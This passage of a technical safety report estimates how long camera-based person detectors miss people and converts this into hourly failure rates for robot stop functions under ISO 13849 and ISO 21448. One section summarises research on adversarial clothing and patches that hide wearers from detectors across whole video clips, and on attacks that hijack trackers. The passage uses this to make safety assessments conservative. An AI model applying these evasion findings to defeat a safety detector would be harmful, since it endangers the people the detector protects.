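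There is less evidence on lighting. The 2016 analysis found no link between low contrast and low detection scores. Kurzidem and colleagues warn that a network can learn the wrong distinction if all its good examples come from daytime and all its bad ones from the night. Unlike the other causes, poor light can affect everyone in view at once and last for hours.

The following durations are estimates based on how people move and work, not measurements:

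| Cause of the miss | What ends it | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the pixel grid, camera noise | Any small movement | One or a few frames |
| Legs together in mid-step | The next half-step | A few tenths of a second |
| Large box carried in front | Putting it down or turning | Often the whole approach |
| Tying a shoe, kneeling at a machine | Standing up | Seconds to minutes |
| Legs behind a bench or pallet | Stepping out | From a second to a whole task |
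| Suit that covers the whole body | Taking it off | Hours |

### Near the threshold and far below it

Some misses flicker and others persist because a miss is only a score below a threshold. Suppose a person's score in each frame is the sum of two parts. The first depends on posture, clothing, distance and occlusion, and changes slowly. The second is jitter from pixel positions and noise, and differs in every frame. If the slow part is close to the threshold, the jitter moves the score back and forth across it, and the detection flickers. If the slow part is far below the threshold, the jitter rarely lifts the score over it, and the miss persists.

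In the next table, the jitter follows a normal distribution and is independent from frame to frame. The distance from the threshold is measured in standard deviations of the jitter.

| Slow part of the score | Missed in 1 frame | In 2 frames | In 5 frames | In 18 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 above the threshold | 16% | 2.5% | 0.01% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| At the threshold | 50% | 25% | 3.1% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
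| 1 below | 84% | 71% | 42% | 4.5% |
| 2 below | 97.7% | 95.5% | 89% | 66% |
| 3 below | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 98% |

When a person is in view for 18 frames, or 1.8 seconds, people near the threshold cause almost no missed encounters. The missed encounters come from people one or more standard deviations below the threshold, and only when the cause of the miss lasts longer than the 1.8 seconds. When someone steps out from behind the nearer pallet and the detector has only two frames, people at the threshold matter too, because the detector misses a quarter of them. Reducing flicker therefore helps most when the view is short, and only removing the lasting causes makes much difference when it is long.

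Khoshkdahan and colleagues report miss rates at several confidence thresholds, which give a rough idea of how many missed people have a matching box that scored just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 recovers some of the missed people. Lowering it to zero recovers more, and the rest have no matching box at any score.

| Detector | Missed at 0.5 | Best score between 0.25 and 0.5 | Between 0 and 0.25 | No matching box |
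|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 8.1% | 31% of the misses | 54% | 15% |
| F2DNet | 20.1% | 43% | 39% | 18% |
| YOLOv12-X | 27.5% | 31% | 49% | 20% |

Fewer than half of the misses are within 0.25 of the threshold. How many of those would flicker depends on the size of the jitter, which single images can't show. The values in the last column are probably too low, because at a threshold of zero some stray boxes overlap a person by chance.

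Flicker is more harmful to a system that needs several detections in a row. If the detector has an independent 50% chance of finding a person in each frame, a rule that stops at the first detection waits two frames on average. A tracker that needs six in a row waits 126 frames on average, or 4.2 seconds at 30 frames per second. *Albireo* describes a milder form of this problem, in which one missed frame deletes a confirmed object, which then needs several new detections to reappear in the output.

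Methods that make networks more stable may therefore also make misses last longer. Manfredi and Wang blurred the features inside two detectors before each downsampling step, which reduced the difference between best and worst positions by about 30%. Shifman and Weiss propose a way of choosing which part of the image the network processes. It cut the share of images for which a one-pixel shift changes the result to below 5%, with a 1% loss in accuracy. But a perfectly stable detector that misses a person would still miss them after they moved by a pixel, so a stop function would lose the extra chances to detect them that flicker provides. A stability score doesn't show whether a method finds more people or only repeats the same result, so a designer also needs to check this.

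### Measured durations

Few studies directly measure how long detectors miss people. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados come closest, with recordings from a robot moving among pedestrians on a university campus. They count a person as missed when no detection lies within 30 cm of the annotated position, and they find gaps long enough to test trackers on misses of 1.5 seconds. Each gap must lie between detections, so the test leaves out people the detector never found and gaps that lasted until the person disappeared. On the other hand, a detection 40 cm off counts as a miss, although a machine would probably have stopped for it.

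In a separate test, the same researchers deleted blocks of detections from annotated data. The blocks lasted up to 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds, depending on the difficulty level. At 10 frames per second, with block lengths spread evenly over the range, the middle level removes about 5% of detections in blocks that average half a second. This almost exactly matches the robot cell's chain with q = 0.8. The researchers chose these durations to test trackers, so the match shows only what specialists consider plausible.

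*Following the Flow* (2026) divides each target's longest run of misses by the time the target was present, a measure that would suit person detection well. The older methods in its comparison found targets in short bursts separated by frequent periods with few detections. Its targets are small objects seen by event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole images, so the figures can't be applied to people in a hall.

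Other evidence comes from road traffic or crowds. Piazzoni and colleagues fitted probabilities of repeated misses, but their published maps show detection rates instead. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) uses Lyft perception data in a highway-driving failure model that works with error rates. In the crowd videos that He and colleagues analysed, more than a quarter of the mostly hidden people had no linked box for two seconds around a line crossing. Persistent misses therefore aren't limited to people in unusual clothing, although most of the people missed for two seconds were barely visible.

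Errors may also last longer with a fixed camera than in recordings from moving vehicles. Motro and Ghosh describe a false detection beside a road, probably caused by a combination of a bicycle, a signpost and barrier poles, that lasted for several time steps and vanished when the car's viewpoint changed. A ceiling camera's viewpoint never changes, so an error there can end only when the person moves or something in the hall changes.

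None of these measurements comes from a factory. Kurzidem and colleagues recorded their scenes on video but report only the total number of misses, so readers cannot tell whether 1,897 misses were scattered or belonged to a few long episodes. The published work discussed here does not measure the conditional miss probability for a kneeling worker or the distribution of miss durations for people carrying loads or wearing protective clothing.

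### The same person from several cameras

A second camera can help where more frames can't, because it provides a different view immediately. Kurzidem and colleagues rely on this with their three ceiling cameras. Their design depends on how often all three miss the same person at the same moment, but they don't report that figure.

If each of the three cameras missed a person in 25.2% of frames and their misses were independent, all three would miss the same person in 1.6% of frames. With a correlation of 0.3 between cameras, that would rise to 7.2%. Nobody has published a measured correlation for such a room.

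How much the extra cameras help probably depends on the cause of the miss. If a box hides a worker from one camera, another may see the body behind it. The benefit is less certain for a crouching worker, because all three cameras look down from the ceiling and the posture is unusual from each. Seeing a worker from the front or back instead of the side would help little by itself, since the street detectors differed by only 3 to 6 points between these directions. A suit that covers the whole body looks much the same from every angle, so a network that fails to recognize it through one camera will probably fail through the other two.

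## How long deliberately caused misses last

Researchers have better documented how long misses last when someone causes them on purpose. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to make a detector fail, and adversarial clothing covers a whole garment with such a pattern. To test a design, researchers film a person wearing it and count the frames in which a detector misses that person. The share of such frames, called the attack success rate, is a per-frame miss rate.

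Most publications report only the share of frames missed. *VFACamou* (2026), for example, describes outdoor videos in which the wearer's posture, distance and angle to the camera change continuously, and scores five detectors by the fraction of frames without a detection. With a score of 80% on three seconds of video, a robot would stop almost at once if the misses were scattered, but if they formed one unbroken gap at the start, the first detection in the robot cell would come after 2.4 seconds, which is 0.6 seconds too late.

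### Does a pattern work from only a few viewpoints?

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that a moving camera makes printed patterns nearly harmless. They photographed altered pictures of stop signs from two distances. With the pattern that fooled the YOLO detector best close up, it found the altered signs 45% as often as unaltered ones at 0.5 m, but 96% as often at 1.5 m. They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it, recording two frames per second. On one drive the detector took an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognized it in all the others. They concluded that a running majority vote over the frames would be enough protection.

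The evidence was weak, because the detector recognized only 28% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 m. The methods used to make the patterns also didn't allow for changes of distance, and the researchers left open whether anyone could design one that did. Five months later, three of the four researchers published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), with patterns that kept fooling YOLO and Faster R-CNN over digital image sequences. They also made physical versions, but according to Jia and colleagues, these failed in most frames of the sequence.

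*Adversarial T-shirt!* (2019) reports that a printed shirt hid a moving person from the detector in 47% of outdoor video frames, compared with 36% and 17% for two earlier designs. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) reports a rate close to 100% for patterned clothes when the wearer faced the camera or turned their back to it. This held at any confidence threshold above 0.1, so the wearers' scores weren't moving back and forth across the threshold. The effect varied with the type of garment and the distance.

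Single patches still have the weakness that Lu and colleagues described. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested a printed patch 20 times at each combination of distance and angle. The patch was strongest from straight ahead and weaker at 30 degrees to either side. According to *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), some earlier designs worked only within 30 degrees of the front and from 3 to 6 m away. If the camera in the robot cell hung beside the hazard, a person wearing such a design would leave that range after 0.6 seconds, and the detector would still have about 11 frames to detect them.

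Recent clothing works over a wider range of angles and distances. The same 2026 study's own clothes evaded detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one at every angle tested, in steps of 18 degrees around the wearer, and at distances from 2.5 to 20 m. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports a success rate above 90% at most angles of a full turn, whereas the success rate of an older camouflage design varied widely with the angle.

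Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, filmed two people turning in circles 4 m from the camera. One shirt and one pair of trousers hid them from Faster R-CNN in about 96% of frames. With each of nine published defences added in turn, the detector still missed the wearers in at least 65% of frames. The clothes worked worst from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern. From the front, they succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. These figures somewhat overstate the miss rate for a stop function, because a box that overlapped the person by less than half counted as a miss.

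The early argument therefore still holds for small patches and for patterns designed for a different camera position, but no longer for full clothing whose designer knows the detector.

### Whole clips instead of single frames

The best test of independence is in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025), because it also counted the clips in which the detector never found the wearer. The team sewed a shirt and trousers from printed fabric, heat-pressed a pattern onto a plain white hat, and filmed the wearer with a camera 2.5 to 3 m above the ground, starting 3 m away. They recorded 48 clips, four from each of 12 directions, and half of the clips were indoors. Each lasted about three seconds, or 180 frames. A box counted as a detection if its confidence was at least 0.3 and it overlapped the person by at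 least a tenth. That overlap threshold suits a stop function better than the usual half.

YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames. If frames were independent, the probability of missing 180 in a row would be 0.862¹⁸⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹². The detector missed the wearer throughout 19 of the 48 clips (39.6%). The rule for a completely missed clip was slightly stricter than the rule for a missed frame, so the true share may be higher.

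Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with three weaker versions of the clothing: one without the hat, one without optimizing the pattern over whole walking sequences, and one without simulating how cloth moves. The last column gives the effective number of independent frames, introduced earlier, for each result.

| Clothing | Frames missed | Clips missed throughout | Effective independent frames, of 180 |
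|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 86.2% | 39.6% | 6.2 |
| No hat | 61.7% | 12.5% | 4.3 |
| Optimized frame by frame | 71.3% | 4.2% | 9.4 |
| No cloth simulation | 56.6% | 2.1% | 6.8 |

Clothes optimized frame by frame hid the wearer in more frames than the set without a hat, but in fewer complete clips (two against six). Those counts are too small to be sure of the order. The frame-by-frame design differed much more clearly from the full design. Its miss rate was a sixth lower, and its share of completely missed clips was nine-tenths lower.

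Fitting the two-state chain to the full design gives a correlation of about 0.83 between frames a tenth of a second apart, within the range of 0.80 to 0.85 estimated above from the natural errors of the classifiers that Shankar and colleagues tested. Lu, Sibai and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "detector errors are quite random while adversarial effects are quite consistent". These two fits suggest a smaller difference, since natural errors also come in runs and clothing mainly makes the misses far more common. The comparison is rough, because the natural-error figure comes from naming the main object in a picture and the clothing figure comes from finding people. Part of the correlation in the clothing test must come from differences between clips, since each had its own camera direction and background.

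In the robot cell, the person has to stay undetected for only 1.8 seconds. If the clips were representative, at least 40% of people in these clothes would reach the last safe moment undetected, compared with 7% if the 18 frames were independent. The camera height in the clips is close to that of a ceiling camera in a low hall. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, an older camouflage design that worked at eye level hid the wearer in only 21% of frames when the camera looked down at 40 degrees and 58% at 70 degrees. Ceiling mounting therefore protects against some existing patterns, but not against one designed for overhead cameras.

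Running a second network on the same image gives only limited protection against these misses. Zhou and colleagues designed the clothes against YOLOv3 alone, but in the physical test the clothes also hid the wearer from YOLOv8 in 84% of frames, YOLOX in 81%, SSD in 70% and Deformable DETR, which has a different architecture, in 63%.

### Sixty fooled frames in a row

If a system tracks objects, an attack has to make the detector miss an object in many consecutive frames before the system loses it. Jia and colleagues considered an object that already has a track, in a system that deletes tracks after 60 consecutive missed frames, or two seconds of video. They converted this into a required per-frame success rate of 59/60, or 98.3%, and wrote in 2019 that no existing attack had come close to that rate.

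That percentage alone doesn't determine how likely an attack is to succeed. If frames were independent, a pattern that caused misses in 98% of them would cause misses in 60 given consecutive frames with probability 0.98⁶⁰, or about 0.30. Over a 120-frame approach, the run of 60 misses could start at more points, so the probability would rise to 0.65. But if the detector recovered in every 60th frame, the pattern would cause misses in 98.3% of frames and never erase a track.

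In the clothing data, assuming independent frames greatly underestimates how often long runs of misses occur. At a miss rate of 86.2%, independent frames would give a run of 60 misses a probability of one in 7,400. Yet in at least 40% of the clips, the detector missed the wearer for three seconds, longer than the two seconds such a tracker waits. A pattern that causes clustered misses at a rate of 86% can therefore erase a track more often than one that causes scattered misses at 98%. Patterns have also exceeded 98% in favourable conditions. When people wearing the clothes made by Zhang and colleagues walked straight towards the camera or away from it, the undefended detector missed them in 99.2% of frames on average.

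The 60-frame requirement applies only to people the system is already tracking. Someone who arrives wearing the clothes has no track, and the tracker described earlier creates one only after six detections in a row. The pattern can keep that person untracked by causing at least one miss in any six consecutive frames, which is easier than hiding them in every frame.

Attacks aimed at the tracker need far fewer frames. Jia and colleagues replaced the box around a vehicle with one shifted slightly to the side, so that the track moved off in the wrong direction. They digitally altered 20 recorded driving clips and used YOLOv3 as the detector. On average, two or three altered frames were enough. With three frames the attack succeeded almost every time, while hiding the vehicle from the detector for three frames succeeded at most 25% of the time.

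Lin, Chen and colleagues did similar digital tests on pedestrian trackers in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021). Hiding a person for at most 20 frames broke the link to the old track in 62% to 93% of cases, depending on the tracker and the videos, even though these trackers typically keep lost tracks for about 30 frames. An attack that made two overlapping people swap tracks succeeded in 90% to 96% of cases and needed about four frames.

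These results are less serious for a robot that stops whenever any track is nearby than for a vehicle that plans its path around predicted movements. After a swap, both people still have tracks. After a hijacking, the old track remains for up to two seconds, and the real person has no track for about 0.2 seconds, during which they walk 32 cm.

### Tests on complete systems

Two studies led by Ningfei Wang examined how missed detections of stop signs and pedestrians affect a car's driving. In the earlier one, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed altered stop signs on a real road from 45 m down to 4 m. They measured the miss rate in each distance range and used these rates to simulate a car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. Averaged over the five combinations of pattern and detector, the detector missed the sign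 in about 45% of frames, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. Most of the misses happened far from the sign, and the car detected it again before it had to brake.

The researchers then redesigned the patterns for the distances that matter for braking. They also tested an adversarial T-shirt, which they inserted into real video of a pedestrian. For the YOLOv5 detector, the share of frames in which the pedestrian went undetected was:

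| Distance | Original shirt | Redesigned shirt |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| 5–10 m | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| 10–15 m | 17.1% | 61.6% |
| 15–20 m | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| 20–25 m | 37.4% | 58.3% |
| 25–30 m | 72.0% | 89.6% |
| 30–35 m | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| 35–40 m | 92.3% | 64.1% |
| 40–45 m | 91.5% | 61.1% |

Averaged over the nine stretches, the shirts are almost equal, at 53% and 56%, but the car hit the pedestrian in 23% of runs with the original and 80% with the redesigned one. With the original shirt, the car hit the pedestrian in none of ten runs at 25 mph and six of ten at 35 mph, because a faster car has to brake while the pedestrian is still at a distance where the shirt works. Over all three detectors tested, the collision rates were 47% with the original shirt and 82% with the redesigned one.

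These collision rates may be too low. The simulation dropped each detection at random with the measured probability, so misses within a stretch of road were independent. One of the stop-sign patterns caused 9.6% misses between 15 and 20 m. If misses are independent, a tracker that deletes a track after six misses in a row has less than a one-in-a-million chance of losing the sign in any given six frames. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.8, the chance is about 3%. The finding that older patterns never caused a violation therefore depends partly on the assumption of independent misses, which the clothing tests contradict.

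Attacks on commercial cars have had mixed results. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), altered signs consistently misled the sign recognition of one production car in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published patterns for hiding signs, using publicly available networks because the cars' software is secret, and drove past altered stop and speed-limit signs at 5 mph. In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, the car recognized the sign on all three drives. In the other two, both involving stop signs and the same car, it failed on all three.

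Every combination gave the same result on all three of its drives. If the six failures had fallen at random among the 90 drives, the chance of their forming two complete sets of three would have been less than one in a million. Whether a pattern works on a given car is therefore nearly fixed, at least in constant sunshine and at constant speed, so repeating the drive, like taking another frame, does not add an independent trial.

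Wang, Xie and colleagues traced part of the low success rate to memory. Three of the four cars still had a sign in memory a minute after the researchers hid it, even if it had been visible for only one second. To defeat such a car, a pattern has to work during the whole approach. The researchers estimate the chance of this by multiplying success rates over successive stretches of road, which again assumes independence. For three patterns with average success rates of 87%, 57% and 48%, the estimates are 45%, 7% and 5%.

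An upper limit doesn't require that assumption. If the car remembers a sign after one detection, a pattern can't hide the sign for the whole approach more often than it does in the stretch where it works least often, however strongly the frames are correlated. For the three patterns, this limit is 57%, 10% and 3%. The third estimate is above its limit because the calculation allows for cars that need up to a second to memorize a sign, and averages neighbouring stretches. A safety engineer could use the same limit for detecting people with a robot that stays stopped after one detection until somebody restarts it, because a pattern would also have to work at its weakest angle and distance.

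### Why there is no hourly rate

For deliberately caused misses, the conversion to dangerous failures per hour has a simple form:

failures per hour = encounters with a pattern per hour × probability that the pattern works for the whole encounter.

Tests can measure the second factor, at least for a particular pattern, detector and camera position, but the first depends on what people intend to do. Publishing an article about how relays fail doesn't change a relay's failure rate, but publishing a printable shirt design could raise the number of encounters at every site that uses the same detector. Years without an incident before publication would therefore be weak evidence about the years after it.

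There is still a reasonable case for assuming an upper bound. A factory usually knows who enters and often supplies the work clothes, so it can test those garments and restrict others. The person the pattern hides is the one the robot would hit, which removes most motives for wearing it near a machine. Patterns also often fail against systems their designers couldn't examine, as happened with the commercial cars.

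A bound also gives people a figure they can check. If a clothing pattern hides its wearer for the whole encounter 40% of the time, as in the clips by Zhou and colleagues, staying below the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour requires fewer than one such encounter in 400,000 hours, or 46 years of nonstop operation. One visitor a year in such clothes would produce 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, too many even for PL b. The operator can judge whether "less than once in 46 years" is believable for a locked hall or a public warehouse shop.

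One reason to treat deliberate misses separately is that the second factor isn't stable either. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector hardened by training on altered images. Clothes designed for the ordinary detector hid the wearer from the hardened one in only 5% of frames, but clothes designed for the hardened detector hid the wearer in 77%. The first figure was low because the clothes were designed without knowledge of the hardened detector. A person who wants to defeat a system will choose the pattern that works best against it, so an average over published patterns is the wrong input. The wearer may not be the one who intends harm, since somebody else could print the fabric or supply the uniforms.

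On this view, the engineer should assume that the pattern always works and ask what still prevents an injury. In the hourly calculation, people hidden by the pattern would then count the same way as the group whom the detector never finds. Protection would have to come from a fence, a limit on the robot's speed and force, or a sensor that doesn't rely on the same appearance. A second camera of another type isn't automatically such a sensor, since the clothing evaded combined visible and thermal detectors.

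The two approaches can be combined if the analysis separates accidental misses from deliberate ones. A site can use its own cameras to estimate how often people unknowingly wear a print that confuses the detector, and include that rate in the hourly figure. For people who set out to defeat the detector, any arrival rate would be a guess about their plans. It is safer to leave them out of the hourly figure, state the exclusion next to it, and design for the case in which the pattern works.

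## From missed people to failures per hour: exposure and demand

The chance of a missed encounter is a probability per person, and machine safety limits are rates per hour. The number of people who approach in an hour connects the two:

dangerous failures per hour = encounters per hour × P(missed encounter).

This holds whether or not frames are independent, because independence affects only the miss probability. The encounter rate and the miss probability must refer to the same people. If 100 people an hour walk past a robot at a distance and six walk up to it, the encounter rate is six per hour, and the miss probability must be the probability of missing someone who walks up.

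Counting encounters is much easier than measuring the miss probability, but the count shouldn't come from the detector's own log, which leaves out everyone the detector missed. A door counter or a light barrier avoids this problem.

### The robot cell, per hour

Suppose six people an hour walk into the robot cell and the safety function must meet PL d, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The detector must then miss fewer than about one person in six million, a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter. The next table applies the hourly formula to the models from the earlier sections, for a person in plain view for 18 frames and an overall miss rate of about 5% per frame.

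| How misses behave | Missed encounters | Failures per hour | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent frames | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2 × 10⁻²³ | longer than the age of the universe |
| Markov chain, q = 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 50 years |
| Markov chain, q = 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.007 | 6 days |
| One person in 1,000 never found | 0.1% | 0.006 | 7 days |
| Beta-distributed miss rates | 0.26% | 0.016 | 2.7 days |

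Only independent frames meet the limit. The chain with q = 0.5 exceeds it by a factor of 2.3, and q would have to fall to about 0.48 to comply. The classifier errors examined earlier implied a higher q, about 0.8 or more, between frames a tenth of a second apart.

If the detector never finds one person in a thousand, the dangerous failure rate is 6,000 times the limit. To meet the limit, the detector could consistently miss no more than one person in six million. A single worker can cause the rate to exceed the limit if the detector never recognizes that worker's protective suit. If the worker enters once per eight-hour shift, the rate is 0.125 per hour, however well the detector finds everyone else.

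Not every entry offers 18 frames, so the encounters have to be sorted by type and added up:

failures per hour = r₁ × P₁ + r₂ × P₂ + …,

where r is the hourly rate of each type and P its miss probability. Suppose one entry in a hundred comes from behind the pallet 1.5 m away, which leaves two frames. Even with independent frames, the system misses one such person in 400, and the result is 0.06 × 0.0025, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. This is 150 times the limit, from 1% of the traffic. The limit would allow only one such entry in 2,500 hours.

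The limit also covers hardware faults, so if the camera, computer and relays together fail dangerously 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, only half of the limit is left for missed people.

### Presence, avoidance and severity

Many missed encounters would end without an injury. The arm may be at the other end of its range, the person may notice it and step back, or the contact may only cause a bruise. An engineer can include these possibilities as further factors:

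serious injuries per hour = encounters per hour × P(missed encounter) × P(arm in the person's path) × P(person can't avoid it) × P(injury is serious).

With invented values of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, the last three factors multiply to 1/16. For the cell where one person in a thousand is never detected, this converts 0.006 failures per hour into about 0.0004 serious injuries per hour, or one every 2,700 hours.

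The engineer may use these factors if the target is a rate of harm, such as injuries or collisions per hour. Applying them to a PL limit risks double counting, because the risk assessment has already used severity, exposure and avoidance to choose the level. The risk graph in ISO 13849-1 bases this choice on whether the injury would be serious, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they could avoid the harm. If the injury is serious and exposure frequent, the required level is PL e when people can hardly avoid the harm and PL d when they can. If an assessor chose PL d because people can step aside, multiplying the calculated failure rate by the chance that they fail to do so would use the same fact twice, since choosing PL d over PL e already relaxed the limit tenfold.

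The PFH calculation doesn't include these factors either. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) follows the ISO 13849-1 procedure for a robot's stop function, which uses the architecture category, the mean time to dangerous failure, the share of dangerous failures that self-tests detect, and the precautions against common-cause failures.

When people rarely enter the area, a detector has fewer dangerous failures per hour, and the required performance level may also be lower. For a relay, exposure matters only in the risk graph. If people enter once per eight-hour shift instead of six times an hour, the detector's calculated failure rate falls by a factor of 48. If the assessor also classifies the exposure as rare and requires PL c instead of PL d, the limit triples. The engineer has to include the encounter rate in the calculation, but can avoid benefiting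 from it twice by keeping the PL d limit for missed people.

Thumm and colleagues multiply by the probability that a wrong prediction leads to contact with the robot. This probability helps determine whether a demand occurred, rather than acting as a presence factor, because a wrong prediction about someone far from the arm doesn't require a stop. Their result still depends on exposure, because it assumes a person spends only 2.3 minutes per hour in the robot's workspace. If their bound grew in proportion to that time, it would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour for someone who worked there for the whole hour, which is too high even for PL b.

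Pai works backwards from a failure target to a per-image miss rate for the camera that warns pilots about no-entry signs. Aviation guidance allows failures with minor consequences at a rate of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. The safety analysis allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, which gives the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign used earlier. If the system needs six detections in 12 images, and the images are independent, the network can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet that limit.

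Pai concedes that the images aren't independent, but argues that independence is assumed only to set the requirement and that developers must then verify the system on real, correlated sequences. That verification could easily fail. In the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.3, a network that exactly met the 12.4% requirement would miss about 6% of signs, almost 300 times the allowance.

The example also allows a less obvious kind of double counting. The failure is classed as minor partly because pilots look out for signs themselves and the camera is only an additional safeguard. Multiplying by the chance that the pilots overlook the sign would count their attention twice.

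### The formula in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), explicitly includes these factors. It covers hazards caused by gaps in a system's specification or by insufficient performance. A detector that overlooks a kneeling worker would fit that description, but the standard applies only to road vehicles.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, examine a formula from one of its annexes:

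A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C).

A_H is the accepted rate of a particular harm. Dividing it by three probabilities gives R_HB, the allowable rate of the hazardous behaviour that can cause that harm. These are the probabilities that the behaviour occurs in circumstances where it can do harm (E), that nobody can then control the situation (C), and that the result is severe enough to count (S).

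The standard's example is a car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how to get the accepted rate from traffic statistics, as the number of rear-end collisions that human drivers cause per kilometre. To use invented numbers, suppose that rate is one in 10 million km, another car is close behind in 10% of false brakings, its driver can't react in time in 10% of those cases, and half of the resulting collisions are severe enough to count. The car may then brake falsely once in 50,000 km instead of once in 10 million.

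The relaxed limit also makes testing much shorter. If false brakings follow a Poisson distribution, a test without any such event has to cover

τ = −ln(1 − α) / R_HB

to demonstrate the limit with confidence α. At 95% confidence, this is 30 million km without the three factors and 150,000 km with them. The Poisson distribution assumes that events are independent, so a run of successive missed frames must count as one event.

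ISO 21448 has not already used the factors to set its target. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, uses exposure, controllability and severity to assign an integrity level. According to Putze and colleagues, the first risk evaluation in ISO 21448 omits exposure and depends only on whether severity and controllability are zero. They criticize the standard for not explaining this simplification.

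They also find three problems with the formula that would all affect a factory that borrowed it. The first is that each probability should depend on all the earlier steps, not just the previous one. A worker who is tying a shoe is harder to detect and slower to move away, and their head is closer to the height of a low-mounted arm. The average chance of avoidance across everyone would therefore be too high for the people the detector misses.

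The second problem is that the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, while several may lead to the same harm. Putze and colleagues replace it with a sum over combinations of triggering condition (T), behaviour (B) and hazardous event (E):

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B, T) × P(harm|E, B, T).

In the robot cell, T could be a person entering with a large box, B the robot continuing to move, and E the person and the arm reaching the same spot. Separate terms would cover people in protective suits and people who kneel. The sum can exceed the true probability if several combinations occur together, so it is a conservative estimate.

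The third problem is that the standard's example treats the probabilities as known from field data, but they can depend on the system. A self-driving car that prefers highways meets different hazards from one that avoids them. In a factory, people may start taking a shortcut past a robot once its fence is gone, and a count of entries made while the fence stood would then be too low.

Betschinske and colleagues describe another formula from the standard's annexes, nearly identical to the hourly formula for the robot cell. It multiplies the expected frequency of a triggering condition by the probability of hazardous behaviour when that condition occurs. In the example, the hazardous behaviour is a late or missed detection, which can only happen if there is an object to detect. Engineers can estimate the two factors in separate tests and multiply their upper limits. If each limit has 97.5% confidence,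 the product has at least 95%, because the two 2.5% chances of error add up to at most 5%.

### Missed frames, gaps and missed encounters

In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) estimate how long an automated car would drive before a perception error caused a serious collision. They multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error leads to a collision:

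λ = λ_p × p_S.

The mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1/λ. The result is compared with human drivers, who cause or suffer a serious accident about once every 130,000 hours on German highways. The target is therefore a rate of harm, so a situation factor is legitimate.

They calculated that factor from 150 hours of highway traffic filmed by drones. They counted a situation as dangerous if the car ahead was braking or a faster car was less than five seconds from hitting it.

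| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 0.072 |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 0.113 |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 0.014 |
| All | 100% | | 0.199 |

The text once gives the total as 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed range alone, but its requirements use 0.199. They allow 5 × 10⁻⁶ relevant perception errors per hour for a target of one serious collision per million hours.

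For the error rate, they ran a lidar-based detector on 25,200 frames (1.4 hours) from a public driving dataset released by the ride-hailing company Lyft. The detector made three misses that were serious enough to cause a severe collision, and these lasted 17 frames in total. Dividing 17 by 1.4 gives 12.1 missed frames per hour. The paper prints this as 12.1 errors per second, which is impossible because the recordings have only five frames per second. Multiplying the hourly rate by 0.199 gives 2.4 failures per hour, or about 0.4 hours between failures.

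Counting the three misses as three events instead of 17 gives 2.1 events per hour and about 2.3 hours between failures. Both estimates are far below 130,000 hours, but they differ by a factor of almost six. Treating the 17 frames as independent would also make the estimate look more precise, with a 95% range of about 0.3 to 0.7 hours instead of 0.8 to 11 hours for three events.

Oboril and colleagues note that their model treats every frame as a new situation, so one miss lasting 500 frames counts the same as 100 misses of five frames each. They write that the two cases differ significantly in practice, and they planned to add the duration of misses to the model.

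Counting events doesn't fully solve the problem, because a short gap may cause no collision at all. The robot cell shows how far apart the possible counts can be. With six entries an hour, 18 frames each and a 5% miss rate, the expected numbers per hour are:

| What counts as a failure | Independent frames | Markov chain, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every missed frame | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Every separate gap | 5.1 | 1.3 |
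| Every encounter missed throughout | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.007 |

Both columns have the same number of missed frames, so that count doesn't show how long misses last. Counting gaps makes the more dangerous detector look better, because its gaps are fewer and longer. Only the last row counts people the robot would fail to stop for.

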